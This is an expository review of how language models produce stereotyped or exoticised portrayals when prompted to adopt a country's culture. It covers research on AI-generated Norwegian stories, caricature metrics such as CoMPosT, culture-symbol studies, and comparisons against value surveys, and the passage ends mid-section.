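# Stereotyped caricature when language models are asked to adopt a culture

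## What cultural prompting is and what counts as a caricature

Cultural prompting means telling a large language model which country or culture to answer for, write for or speak as. People do this because, without such an instruction, a model tends to answer as if for the United States or a similar society. The instruction changes the output, but it often replaces the Western answer with a stereotype of the country. How this happens is less clear.

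Norway is a good example. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers sent OpenAI's model gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" fifty times in January 2025. Twenty of the fifty stories were titled "The Whispering Pines". The heroine, usually named Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, lives in a small village by a fjord or a mountain, or has just returned to it from the city. In the forest she meets a guardian spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she restores the balance, typically by organising the village. Rettberg and Wigers, who work at the University of Bergen, did not recognise Norway in these stories. Freya is a very rare name there today, and deep pine forests do not usually grow beside fjords. The best-known Norwegian folk tales have nearly the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves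 home for good, outwits his opponents and wins the princess.

The same prompt with "American" in place of "Norwegian" mostly produced stories about a woman who returns from the big city to her small hometown and saves it by organising a community event. So the Norwegian stories had two faults. Their scenery reflected a foreigner's idea of Norway, and their plot was much the same as the American one.

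### The Western default and the usual remedy

The term "cultural prompting" comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They put ten questions from international value surveys to five of OpenAI's GPT models, described the respondent only as "an average human being", and got answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Newer models still have this Western default. Without a cultural prompt, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were closest to the United States among the six countries in *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025). In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) found that when the prompt named no society, four recent models gave ratings that closely matched the ones each gave for the United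 States by name. The match with the ratings of actual American survey respondents was less distinctive, so the default is a model's picture of the United States, which may be inaccurate.

Tao and colleagues' remedy was to name a country in the prompt, telling the model to answer as, for example, an average human being born and living in Jordan. Writing the prompt in the local language instead does not reliably bring out local values, and it cannot distinguish between the many countries that share Arabic or Spanish. It also doesn't help people who have to write in English for work but want the text to reflect their own values rather than American ones. Retraining a model on local material can help, but few can afford it. Naming the country takes one sentence and works in any language, and in Tao and colleagues' tests it moved the model's answers closer to the survey averages for most countries.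 Social scientists also use this method to simulate survey respondents from places where they have not run the survey.

The result of cultural prompting depends on what the model has learned about the country. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) illustrates the problem with the phrase "the Asian person". People seldom mention their own identity when they write about other things, so an explicit label like this tends to appear more in text about a group than in text by its members. A prompt that names the group therefore leads the model to draw on text about the group, and outsiders may have written much of it.

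### Stereotype, caricature, homogeneity, exoticism

These four words name different faults, and a text can have one without the others, though writers on this subject often use the words interchangeably.

A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like. Psychologists have long disputed whether it must also be false. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, quote Gordon Allport's classic definition, "an exaggerated belief associated with a category". *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations* leaves accuracy out of the definition and treats it as something to check, though it counts beliefs about national character among the inaccurate stereotypes. The neutral definition suits language models better because it lets researchers measure how wrong a portrayal is instead of assuming that it is wrong. What people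 recognise as a stereotype also depends on their perspective. Spliethöver, Lötfering and Bachmann (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, tested how well models detect stereotypes in American, Dutch and Chinese contexts. The models did not reliably take the context into account and saw stereotypes too often, which is a reason for caution about any study that uses a model as the judge.

A caricature exaggerates what is thought distinctive of a group and leaves out the rest. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) take two conditions for it from the theory of drawn caricature. The portrayal must individuate, meaning that one can tell from it who the subject is, and it must exaggerate the features that make this possible. A story in which Norwegians herd camels is wrong but not a caricature, because nobody could identify Norway from it. An answer that differs between Norway and Jordan is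 not a caricature either if it differs because Norwegians and Jordanians do differ on the question. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 kept to the topic of computers and electronics when speaking as "a person", but dropped the topic for matters of identity when speaking as a nonbinary person.

Homogeneity is the similarity of a model's outputs to one another, which researchers usually compute from word overlap or from embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together). A related phenomenon in human perception is the out-group homogeneity effect, which Judd and colleagues (1995) describe as the tendency to see members of another group as less diverse and more stereotypic than those members see themselves. Graham and colleagues use a crude joke about the Irish to distinguish exaggeration from overgeneralisation. Saying that the Irish are drunk every day exaggerates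 a trait, while saying that every Irish person is drunk every day extends it to everybody. Judd and Park (1993) had already made this distinction measurable in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*. They separated mistakes about how strongly a group has its stereotypic traits from mistakes about how much its members vary, and both from a general tendency to rate the group too kindly or too harshly.

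Exoticism is the portrayal of a culture as strange, traditional or picturesque from an outsider's point of view. The idea goes back to Edward Said's account of Orientalism, the Western habit of describing the East in ways that maintained Western authority over it. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) builds on Said and argues that exoticism is not just national stereotyping. South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of image generators, described similar "outsider gazes", including the tourist's. Text can exoticize a culture through its choice of details alone. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that a model trained mostly on American data will connect "fjord" with cruises and Disney's *Frozen*, while one trained on a local newspaper might connect it with ferries, factories and fishing. Cruise ships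 do sail up the fjords, so a story full of them can be accurate in every sentence and still show the place only as a visitor sees it.

The American stories in the same experiment are homogeneous but don't exoticize American culture. Twenty-three of the fifty have titles that begin "The Last Train", so they are about as repetitive as the Norwegian ones, yet Rettberg and Wigers think they probably come closer to how Americans see themselves. A set of stories can also be varied and still be a caricature, as fifty Norwegian stories with fifty different plots would be if every one had a troll in it.

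### Two ratios

Researchers can use surveys to measure exaggeration and homogeneity because thousands of people have answered the same questions. In an invented example, people in country A average 4 on a question with answers from 1 to 10, and people in country B average 6. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average, is 2.4 in both countries. Two models then answer the question many times as people from A and as people from B.

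| Invented figures | Average, A | Average, B | Standard deviation within each country | Between-country ratio | Within-country ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Model 2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The last two columns come from these definitions:

- between-country ratio = standard deviation of the model's country averages ÷ standard deviation of the human country averages
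- within-country ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers for a country ÷ standard deviation of people's answers in that country

With only two countries, the between-country ratio is the model's gap divided by the human gap, which is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 for Model 1 and 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 for Model 2. A value above 1 means the model overstates national differences, and a value below 1 means it understates them. The within-country ratio is 0.5 ÷ 2.4 for both models, so both homogenise, losing about four-fifths of the human spread. Model 1 also exaggerates the difference between the two countries, while Model 2 makes them look almost alike.

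If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a random real person from A gives a higher answer than a random real person from B about 28% of the time, although A has the lower average. In Model 1 this almost never happens, so nationality nearly always predicts which of the two answers is higher. In Model 2 it happens about 29% of the time, nearly the same as among real people, because the gap and the spread have shrunk by nearly the same factor. A researcher who measured the gap in units of each group's own standard deviation, as is common in psychology, would find nothing wrong with Model 2.

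Eriksson and colleagues use the between-country ratio in this form, calculating it separately for each everyday situation across 90 societies. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses variants of both ratios to compare groups by age, education and continent instead of nation. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) measures spread within a country by the variance, as a share of the largest variance the answer scale allows. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the same loss looks larger when measured this way. A ratio of 0.21 in standard deviations becomes 0.04 in variance.

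Neither ratio depends on which country comes out higher. A model that swapped the two averages, giving A the 6 and B the 4, with a standard deviation of 2.4, would still score a perfect 1 on both. Eriksson and colleagues therefore treat the size of the differences and their pattern as separate questions, and check the pattern by correlating the model's country averages with the human ones. Multiplying this correlation by the between-country ratio gives the slope, which is how far the model's averages move, on average, for each point by which the human averages differ. A model with a ratio of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 has a slope of 0.75. It spreads countries too widely, but much of the extra spread is error, and it understates the real differences.

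The within-country ratio also has a weakness, because its meaning depends on the prompt. Tao and colleagues asked for "an average human being", so a model that gives nearly the same answer each time has arguably followed that instruction. Low variety is a fault only if the task was to represent a population, or to write fifty stories that a reader would expect to differ. The ratio can't be calculated for the stories, because Rettberg and Wigers had no set of fifty Norwegian stories, written by Norwegians to the same brief, to use as the denominator.

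### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Both ratios treat a country as one culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) objects that national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences and leave out diasporas. Its example is a test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Of the 57 papers on culture and language technology reviewed in *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), 36% used nationality as their proxy for culture, and 28% admitted that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group. Language, the main alternative, is no finer. It is the chief proxy in 72.8% of the papers in *CultureMINE* (2026), compared with 22.2% for countries and regions.

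Countries are still used as a proxy for culture because survey data is organised by country, and because even a crude proxy can show that a model serves some parts of the world badly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) also makes this second defence. But the proxy affects what the ratios mean. A spread of 2.4 within a country may reflect several communities with quite different views. The national average would then describe none of them, and a model that reproduced it perfectly would still portray a typical citizen who does not exist. The prompt is also partly responsible, since asking for "a Norwegian story" already implies that the story should be recognisably Norwegian.

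### Three readings of the failure

If caricature is the opposite of the Western default, then naming a country pushes the model away from the West and past the people it should represent. The between-country ratio and the slope should both be above 1, with the worst exaggeration for the countries furthest from the West. People exaggerate in this way about politics. Graham and colleagues asked Americans to fill in a moral questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. The imagined gap in how much weight each side gives to harm was 1.31 points, while the gap between the actual liberals and conservatives in the sample was 0.57. The imagined gap was in the right direction but about 2.3 times as large. Stereotypes don't always exaggerate, though. An earlier study that Graham and colleagues cite, of white students' beliefs about Black students, found some underestimation of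 the differences.

On another reading, the model keeps its default values and plots and only adds national symbols, as the Norwegian stories suggest. This predicts a between-country ratio below 1 on questions of value and many cultural markers, which are the names, dishes, places and garments that signal a country. Stories for different countries should look much alike once these markers are masked. This is called *templated localisation*, and *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) tests for it in roughly this way.

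The wrong average and the lost variety may instead be separate faults with separate causes. If so, the within-country ratio should be low everywhere, for the United States as much as for Ghana and even when the prompt names no country, whatever the between-country ratio is. Fixing one fault should also leave the other in place. Abels and colleagues make this assumption and use one procedure for the averages and another for the spread.

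The first two readings contradict each other wherever both apply to the same answers. The idea that the faults are separate is compatible with either reading, but it means that models don't lose variety because their answers have become more foreign. Surveys and stories can also give different results. A model could understate how much Norwegians and Ghanaians differ in their values and still put a forest spirit in every Norwegian story.

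## The first tests for exaggeration and for treating a culture as foreign

Calculating the between-country and within-country ratios requires human answers to the same question, which usually don't exist for open-ended text. In 2023, researchers who used language models to simulate people could check the results either by seeing whether the model reproduced a known finding or by judging whether the text seemed believable. The first method works mainly for multiple-choice answers and proves little if the finding was in the training data. Cheng and colleagues distrusted the second because people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. They therefore devised CoMPosT, a measure of caricature that compares a model's text only with other texts by the same model.

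### How CoMPosT works

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write online comments, using prompts such as "A nonbinary person posted the following comment on health to an online forum". They used fifteen personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and plain "person". Each of the thirty topics had a general and a specific wording, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?". GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for each combination. In a second experiment, GPT-4 used the same personas to answer thirty questions from American opinion polls as if in an interview, without the answer options.

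The calculation has five steps. The example here is a nonbinary person commenting on how to dress for a funeral.

1. GPT-4 writes two more sets of comments for comparison. In the default-person set, "a person" comments on how to dress for a funeral. In the default-topic set, a nonbinary person posts a comment and the prompt gives no topic.
2. The researchers turn every comment into an embedding and train a classifier to separate the nonbinary person's funeral comments from the default person's. They train it on 80% of the comments, and its accuracy on the other 20% is the individuation score. Guessing would give 0.5, and a group that scores no higher cannot be a caricature on this definition.
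3. They compare how often each word occurs in the two comparison sets and keep the words that are significantly more common in one of them. The nonbinary list includes "gender", "identity" and "society", and the funeral list includes "family", "deceased" and "black".
4. They represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it, average over each list, and subtract the funeral average from the nonbinary one. The result is an axis that runs from talk about funeral dress to talk about nonbinary identity.
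5. They measure how closely each comment lines up with the axis (its cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1), average this for each set of comments, and rescale the result:

- exaggeration score = (target comments − default-person comments) ÷ (default-topic comments − default-person comments)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the default-person comments average −0.3, the default-topic comments 0.5 and the target comments 0.1. The score is then 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the nonbinary person's comments keep to the topic as closely as the default person's do. A score of 1 means the funeral comments are as much about being nonbinary as comments written with no topic.

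The classifier distinguished every persona from the default person more often than chance. In the interviews, its accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona because the answers varied less, which made them easier to separate. Individuation therefore partly measures homogeneity, and it was not useful for comparing the interview personas.

The exaggeration scores differed more. Among the forum comments, they were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. When GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person about how to read guitar music, it described an "empowering journey" and an accepting guitar community but said little about reading music. General topics such as health and relationships produced more exaggeration than specific ones. The scores fell as Cheng and colleagues narrowed "health" down to a question about the best thing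 the writer had done for their mental health during a dark period. This matters for cultural prompting because a request for "a Norwegian story" gives the model hardly any topic besides Norway.

None of the fifteen personas has a nationality, though. The Asian, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern ones come closest, but few of their defining words relate to a particular place. The Middle-Eastern list includes "culture", "diverse", "rich" and "share", and the Hispanic list includes "heritage", "proud" and "traditions". A researcher could run the same calculation on "a Norwegian person", but if the model's unspecified "person" is in effect an American, the score would measure the persona's distance from an American default. An American persona would then probably get a low individuation score, however stereotyped it was.

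### Accurate portrayals that score as caricatures

An accurate portrayal can score as a caricature in CoMPosT, because the calculation includes no text by the people portrayed. For example, Norwegians may in fact tend to bring up skiing and cabins when they discuss health. If GPT-4 also brings these up whenever it speaks as a Norwegian without being given a topic, a simulated comment on health that mentions them gets a high score, even if a Norwegian would find it natural.

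Cheng and colleagues' axis partly protects against this, because a word that is equally common in both comparison sets appears on neither list. "Traditions" is on the Hispanic list when the topic is relationships, but it probably wouldn't be if the topic were holidays and traditions, where the default person uses the word too. The protection only applies when the topic itself brings up the group's supposed interests.

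The measure also misses stereotypes. Without a topic, GPT-4 often wrote product reviews when it spoke as a man or a woman, so the words that supposedly define a man include "laptop" and "battery", and those for a woman include "vacuum", "cleaner" and "suction". A woman's comment on holidays would have to use words like these to score as a caricature. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the women's comments contained various gender stereotypes and still scored low. The low scores for men and women are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 portrays them well.

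The classifier's test is also looser than the definition of caricature it is supposed to implement. Some difference from the default is enough to pass, so a story about Norwegians herding camels, for example, would pass easily.

*Shachi* (2025), which presents a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, reproduces both CoMPosT scores with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and the same number of personas. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) uses the idea of caricature without the CoMPosT calculation. It examines what happens when caricatured personas interact in a simulated social network, but the personas it varies are political rather than national.

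Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, apply the term to countries and use human survey answers as the baseline instead of the model's own defaults. For each question, they take the share of respondents in a country who chose each option and average these shares over all the countries. They then measure each country's distance from that average with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The score is the mean distance for simulated respondents divided by the mean distance for real ones. They call a score above 100% caricature and a score below 100% flattening.

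Chae and colleagues tested four open-weight models on six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries, and on a personality test in three. When the prompt gave only the respondent's country of birth and residence, the models scored between 184% and 501%. When it added a detailed personality and way of life drawn from a fixed list, they scored between 14% and 59%. Chae and colleagues note that the list was not adapted to each country, which may explain part of the flattening.

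A model can get every national average right and still score as a caricature here, because the distance depends on the spread of answers within countries as well as the gap between them. In the previous section's invented example, people in countries A and B average 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A model that always answered 4 for A and 6 for B would match both averages, but its two sets of answers would not overlap at all. If the human answers are roughly bell-shaped, its score would be around 1,000%. So if simulated respondents from the same country give nearly identical answers, lost variety alone could produce scores of 184% to 501%. Chae and colleagues point out that the score, like the two ratios, also ignores direction.

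### Marking a culture as foreign

A model can also treat a culture as foreign without exaggerating anything, for example in how it introduces a person's dinner. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for this in short descriptions of people from 110 countries and regions. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete English sentences such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The eight topics were food, clothing, favourite music, musical instruments, exercise, films and shows, and the picture and the statue on the neighbour's front door. Each model produced 88,000 completions, 100 on each topic for each country or region.

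To find out what a model associates with each country, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo extract the things mentioned in each completion. They discarded phrases that named nothing specific, such as "traditional Albanian music". For Llama and Mistral, they then paired each remaining item with each of the 110 nationalities in a sentence and calculated the probability the model assigned to it. An item became one of a country's "culture symbols" if the model had produced it for that country and the pairing was more probable than average. They could not get these probabilities for GPT-4, so they kept all of its extracted items. Each of the three lists contains between 10,000 and 15,000 symbols.

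Li and colleagues deliberately didn't have people from each country check the lists, because they wanted to record how the model portrayed each country, whether or not it was correct. Mistral's lists include "swimming" as a symbol of 46 nationalities and "qi gong", a Chinese practice of slow exercise, as a symbol of Austria as well as China. Li and colleagues also tried giving the neighbour an age, but this added little variety. For exercise, only 3.4% of the symbols Mistral produced for 17-year-olds and 5.7% of those for 70-year-olds were ones it hadn't already produced without an age.

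Li and colleagues measured whether a model treats a culture as foreign by counting two kinds of marker. One is the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The other is an explanation in parentheses, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", which implies that the reader won't know the dish. "Couscous and Merguez sausages" has neither. Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing for African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained "traditional" or the culture's name. In Mistral's completions, both kinds of marker were rarest for English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries.

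When the prompt gave no nationality, "traditional" or the name of a culture appeared in at most 10 of 100 completions on any topic, and usually in none. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the model had no nationality to repeat. The comparison between countries is better evidence, but it also has limits. An English sentence about "my neighbor" suggests a reader who doesn't live in Algeria, and a human writer might explain harira to that reader too. The markers also don't show that a description is wrong, since plenty of Algerians eat harira. But it seems implausible that nearly every neighbour from more than twenty countries would be wearing something that calls for the word "traditional" or the name of a culture.

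The markers also miss a lot of stereotyping. Nordic countries are among the least marked, yet the Norwegian stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected were full of fjords and forest spirits.

CULTURE-GEN also allows a rough comparison between this marking and the Western default. When the prompt gave no nationality, GPT-4 and Mistral most often produced symbols that they also associate with Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries. English-speaking and Nordic countries are also among the least marked, as one would expect if models mark a culture less when they treat it as the default. Latin America fits this pattern less well, since Mistral seldom marked it even though Latin American symbols are not among the most common in the texts without a nationality.

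*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) judged whole texts instead of counting markers. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote scripts in which a reporter interviews a local person in one of ten countries. OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the reporter as an insider or an outsider. The researchers chose o4-mini after comparing several models with two human annotators. The share of interviews with an outsider reporter ranged across the five models from 5% to 21% for the United States and from 73% to 94% for Papua New Guinea. For GPT-4o, the share was 6.5% for the United States, 42% for China, 51% for India and 70% for Cuba.

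Wan and colleagues also looked for each country's distinctive words, using the same kind of frequency comparison as Cheng and colleagues. They found "inclusion" and "individualism" for the United States, "piety" and "lantern" for China, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" for Papua New Guinea. Since the United States is the only Western country among the ten, the study can't show whether the models have a Western or a specifically American point of view.

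*Not What, But How* (2026) distinguishes writing from an outsider's perspective from generalising about a group. According to its instructions for human annotators, signs of an outsider include using "they" instead of "we" and showing surface knowledge instead of personal experience. A response counts as generalising if even one sentence contains a national or cultural label, has the grammatical form of a generalisation ("Norwegians are ...") or attributes lasting characteristics to the whole group. Taken literally, this covers any sentence that mentions a nationality, even an accurate one, so the criterion has the same weakness as counting culture names in CULTURE-GEN.

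### Why some cultures get generic or borrowed symbols

Some countries had far fewer symbols than others in CULTURE-GEN, and Li and colleagues suspected that the models had seen less text about those countries. They counted how often each country appears together with each topic in RedPajama, a public re-creation of Llama's training data. For Mistral, countries with more text about their food had more food symbols (a rank correlation of 0.33), but for Llama the correlation was negative on all eight topics. The actual training data of the three models was not public.

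In a follow-up, *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, a model trained on Dolma, a text collection that anyone can search. They repeated the food and clothing prompts for 110 cultures, generated 300 completions for each culture, and traced the resulting symbols in Dolma.

To decide whether the kimono is a *memorised* symbol of Japan, Li and colleagues count the documents that link the two. A document counts if it mentions Japan at least as often as all other cultures together, and if "kimono" and "Japan" occur within 2,048 tokens (word pieces) of each other, the length of text that OLMo-7B processes at once. If it mentions Japan less often than that, but at least half as often as the other cultures together, the two words must be within two sentences of each other. They divide this count by the number of all documents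 that contain "kimono", and do the same for every other culture for which OLMo-7B produced a kimono. If Japan's figure is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they call the kimono memorised. They use a simpler rule for symbols that OLMo-7B produced for five cultures or fewer.

They sort most of the remaining symbols into three groups, here called generic, borrowed and derived. The percentages are shares of OLMo-7B's completions, averaged over the cultures.

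| Type of symbol | Meaning | Example | Food | Clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | Produced for at least half of the 110 cultures | Chicken, jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Borrowed | Memorised for a different culture | A kimono for a Korean | 11% | 4% |
| Derived | A vaguer version of a memorised symbol | "Robe" for kimono | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Memorised | Linked to this culture in the training text | Miso soup for a Japanese person | 4.1% | 0.8% |

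Memorised symbols make up 46% of the different foods that OLMo-7B mentioned but only about 4% of its completions, because it kept repeating the same few generic foods. It probably did so because generic words are much more common in Dolma. Almost every generic clothing word occurs there at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. The higher this ratio, the more cultures the model tended to use the word for, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food.

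Cultures that appear in more documents also have more memorised symbols, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures have even one memorised item of clothing. These correlations are partly a product of the method, though. A culture that Dolma seldom mentions can account for only a small share of the documents about any garment, so it will rarely stand out. The result for generic words does not have this problem, since it only requires counting how often a word occurs and how many cultures get it. The researchers did not test either result by changing the training text and retraining the model.

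OLMo-7B mostly borrowed symbols from cultures with a lot of text. The more documents Dolma has about a culture's food or clothing, the more often the model used that culture's symbols for other cultures (correlations of 0.72 and 0.76). The model had memorised no clothing for Yemen, and about 21% of its clothing completions for Yemen were borrowed.

A symbol that counts as borrowed can still be accurate. Li and colleagues' method assigns the hijab to Iran, so a hijab in Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Indonesia counts as borrowed, although many women there wear one. It likewise assigns biryani to India and counts it as borrowed in Pakistan. Because the method picks out cultures that stand out from the rest, it works poorly for symbols that many cultures share. A kimono for a Korean, however, is a mistake. Li and colleagues found that documents connecting Japan, South Korea and the kimono tend to be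 about fashion, art and Asian culture in general, which may be why the model links the kimono to South Korea. The documents connecting Iran, Saudi Arabia and the hijab are largely about politics and women's rights, so the model probably learned this link more from news and debate than from accounts of how people dress.

To check the memorised symbols, Li and colleagues recruited 257 people who were born in one of eight countries and now live in the United States, and asked them whether each symbol originated in their culture or was emblematic of it. Their answers agreed well with the memorised classification for clothing (an F1 score of 0.845, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for food (0.670). Some of the disagreements show that a model can learn specific things about a country that are not stereotypes. For example, the business suit is a memorised symbol of Japan, and the western-style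 bridal gown is one of India. Neither is emblematic, but people in those countries wear them.

Frequently mentioned cultures don't always get specific symbols either. The United States is one of the most frequently mentioned cultures in Dolma, yet about 96% of its clothing completions are generic, whereas about 42% of Mexico's food completions contain memorised dishes. Perhaps writers seldom describe an American's jeans as American, so the model gives Americans the same clothes as everyone else, which makes American clothes appear to be the norm.

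In this experiment OLMo-7B seldom produced a caricature. It gave most people ordinary clothes, while GPT-4, in CULTURE-GEN, attached "traditional" or the name of the culture to nearly every outfit from Central Asia. The two models differ in size and training text, and GPT-4 was also further trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Li and colleagues wanted to test the effect of such training by comparing Llama 2 and Mistral with and without it, but the safeguards in the trained versions prevented any usable answers. The frequencies in Dolma can therefore help explain why OLMo-7B gave a country generic or borrowed symbols, but not why GPT-4 used "traditional" so often.

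## Value surveys answered as a named country

When a language model answers as someone from a named country, its opinions can be compared with real survey answers from that country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used such answers to test a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They gave the model each question as written, then asked how someone from each of six countries would respond.

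The similarity score measures how closely the probabilities that the model gave to each question's options match the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. It is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions, so 1 means identical answers and 0 means no overlap. This distance is the square root of the divergence that Chae and colleagues used.

When the prompt didn't name a country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country made the answers most similar to that country's. This only ranks countries by similarity, so answers can be closer to Russia's than to any other country's and still be far from what Russians think.

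One survey question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said it was morally unacceptable. With no country named, the model gave this option a probability of 0.8% and mostly answered that it depends on the situation. When asked how a Russian would respond, it gave the option a probability of 73.9%. Naming Russia therefore increased the model's error on this option, from 30 points too low to 43 points too high.

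The most popular answer among Russians was "morally acceptable", which 42.1% chose, but the model gave it only 0.5%, so its error was not just exaggerating the most popular view. In its explanation, the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. It is reasonable to associate the Orthodox Church with Russia, but here that association was a poor guide to Russian opinion. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too little text about each country to learn more than superficial associations. However, this was one question of 2,556, and overall the model's answers moved closer to those of people in the named countries.

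### Countries on a map of values

Tao and colleagues, who proposed cultural prompting as a remedy for the Western default, used far fewer questions and many more countries. Their ten questions are the basis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which political scientists use to compare societies' values. The questions cover happiness, trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and what children should learn. A statistical method, principal component analysis, condenses the answers into two scores. The first runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance, and the second runs from traditional to secular values. Together the scores account for 39% of the variation in people's answers.

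Each of the 107 countries and territories is a point on this map. Tao and colleagues also placed each model's answers on the map and measured their straight-line distance to each country, with and without the country's name in the prompt. They averaged over ten wordings of the prompt for every model except GPT-3, for which they had only one wording.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries helped |
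| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country did not help, or made the results worse, for 19% to 29% of countries. With GPT-4o, the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the results for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland were about as bad. Taiwan was the only non-European country among the five whose distance rose most.

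Finland is the strangest case because GPT-4o's default answers already matched Finland's almost exactly, yet the instruction to answer as a Finn moved them at least 2.23 units across the map, nearly as far as the default lies from the average country. GPT-4o evidently doesn't treat its default answers as Finnish, and it changes its answers even when they already match the country's.

This fits poorly with the idea that caricature is the opposite of the Western default, which predicts the worst exaggeration for the countries furthest from the West. No country was further from GPT-4o's default than Jordan, yet its answers as Jordan were nearly right. But the distances don't show in which direction the Finnish answers went wrong, so GPT-4o may still have exaggerated something about Finland. The map can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because it reduces ten answers to two scores,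 so errors on different questions can cancel out.

### How Western the default is

Both studies found a Western default, in that the models' answers were closer to those of Western countries than to those of others. The answers could still differ widely from Western ones. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

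Which country a model resembles by default also depends on the questions. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, James Luther and Donald Brown gave eight models a survey by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which asks mostly about work and everyday life. Without a cultural prompt, five models gave answers closest to those of the United States among the six countries tested. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4 had been closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, so a model can apparently give liberal answers about abortion and still answer questions about work differently from Americans.

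The country where a model was made seems to matter little. The default answers of both models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were further from China than from any of the other five countries. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models of different origins on 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey, translated into 11 languages, with and without a cultural perspective in the prompt. The models showed very similar patterns, favouring the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a perspective moved the answers towards the right country but didn't remove the bias.

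Japan's place on that list suggests the default isn't simply Western. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe the models' answers as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. A model that keeps choosing the middle option will be close to any country whose averages are near the middle. That might also explain some of the matches with Iran, whose scores on most of Hofstede's dimensions are moderate.

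### Leaving the United States without reaching Japan

Hofstede's survey has 24 questions, each with five possible answers, and produces six scores. For example:

- individualism = 35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work) + constant

Each term is the average rating of how important something is, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 (of little or no importance). The score is high if people care more about free time and interesting work than about a secure job that their family respects. A one-point change in any of these averages changes the score by 35 points.

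Luther and Brown ran the survey 50 times for each combination of model and country, using prompts such as "You are an average person from Japan". They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding the differences between their six scores, and counted a total below about 90, an average of 15 points per score, as strong alignment. The table compares two models with Hofstede's published scores for Japan and the United States. Distances calculated from these scores match those in the paper.

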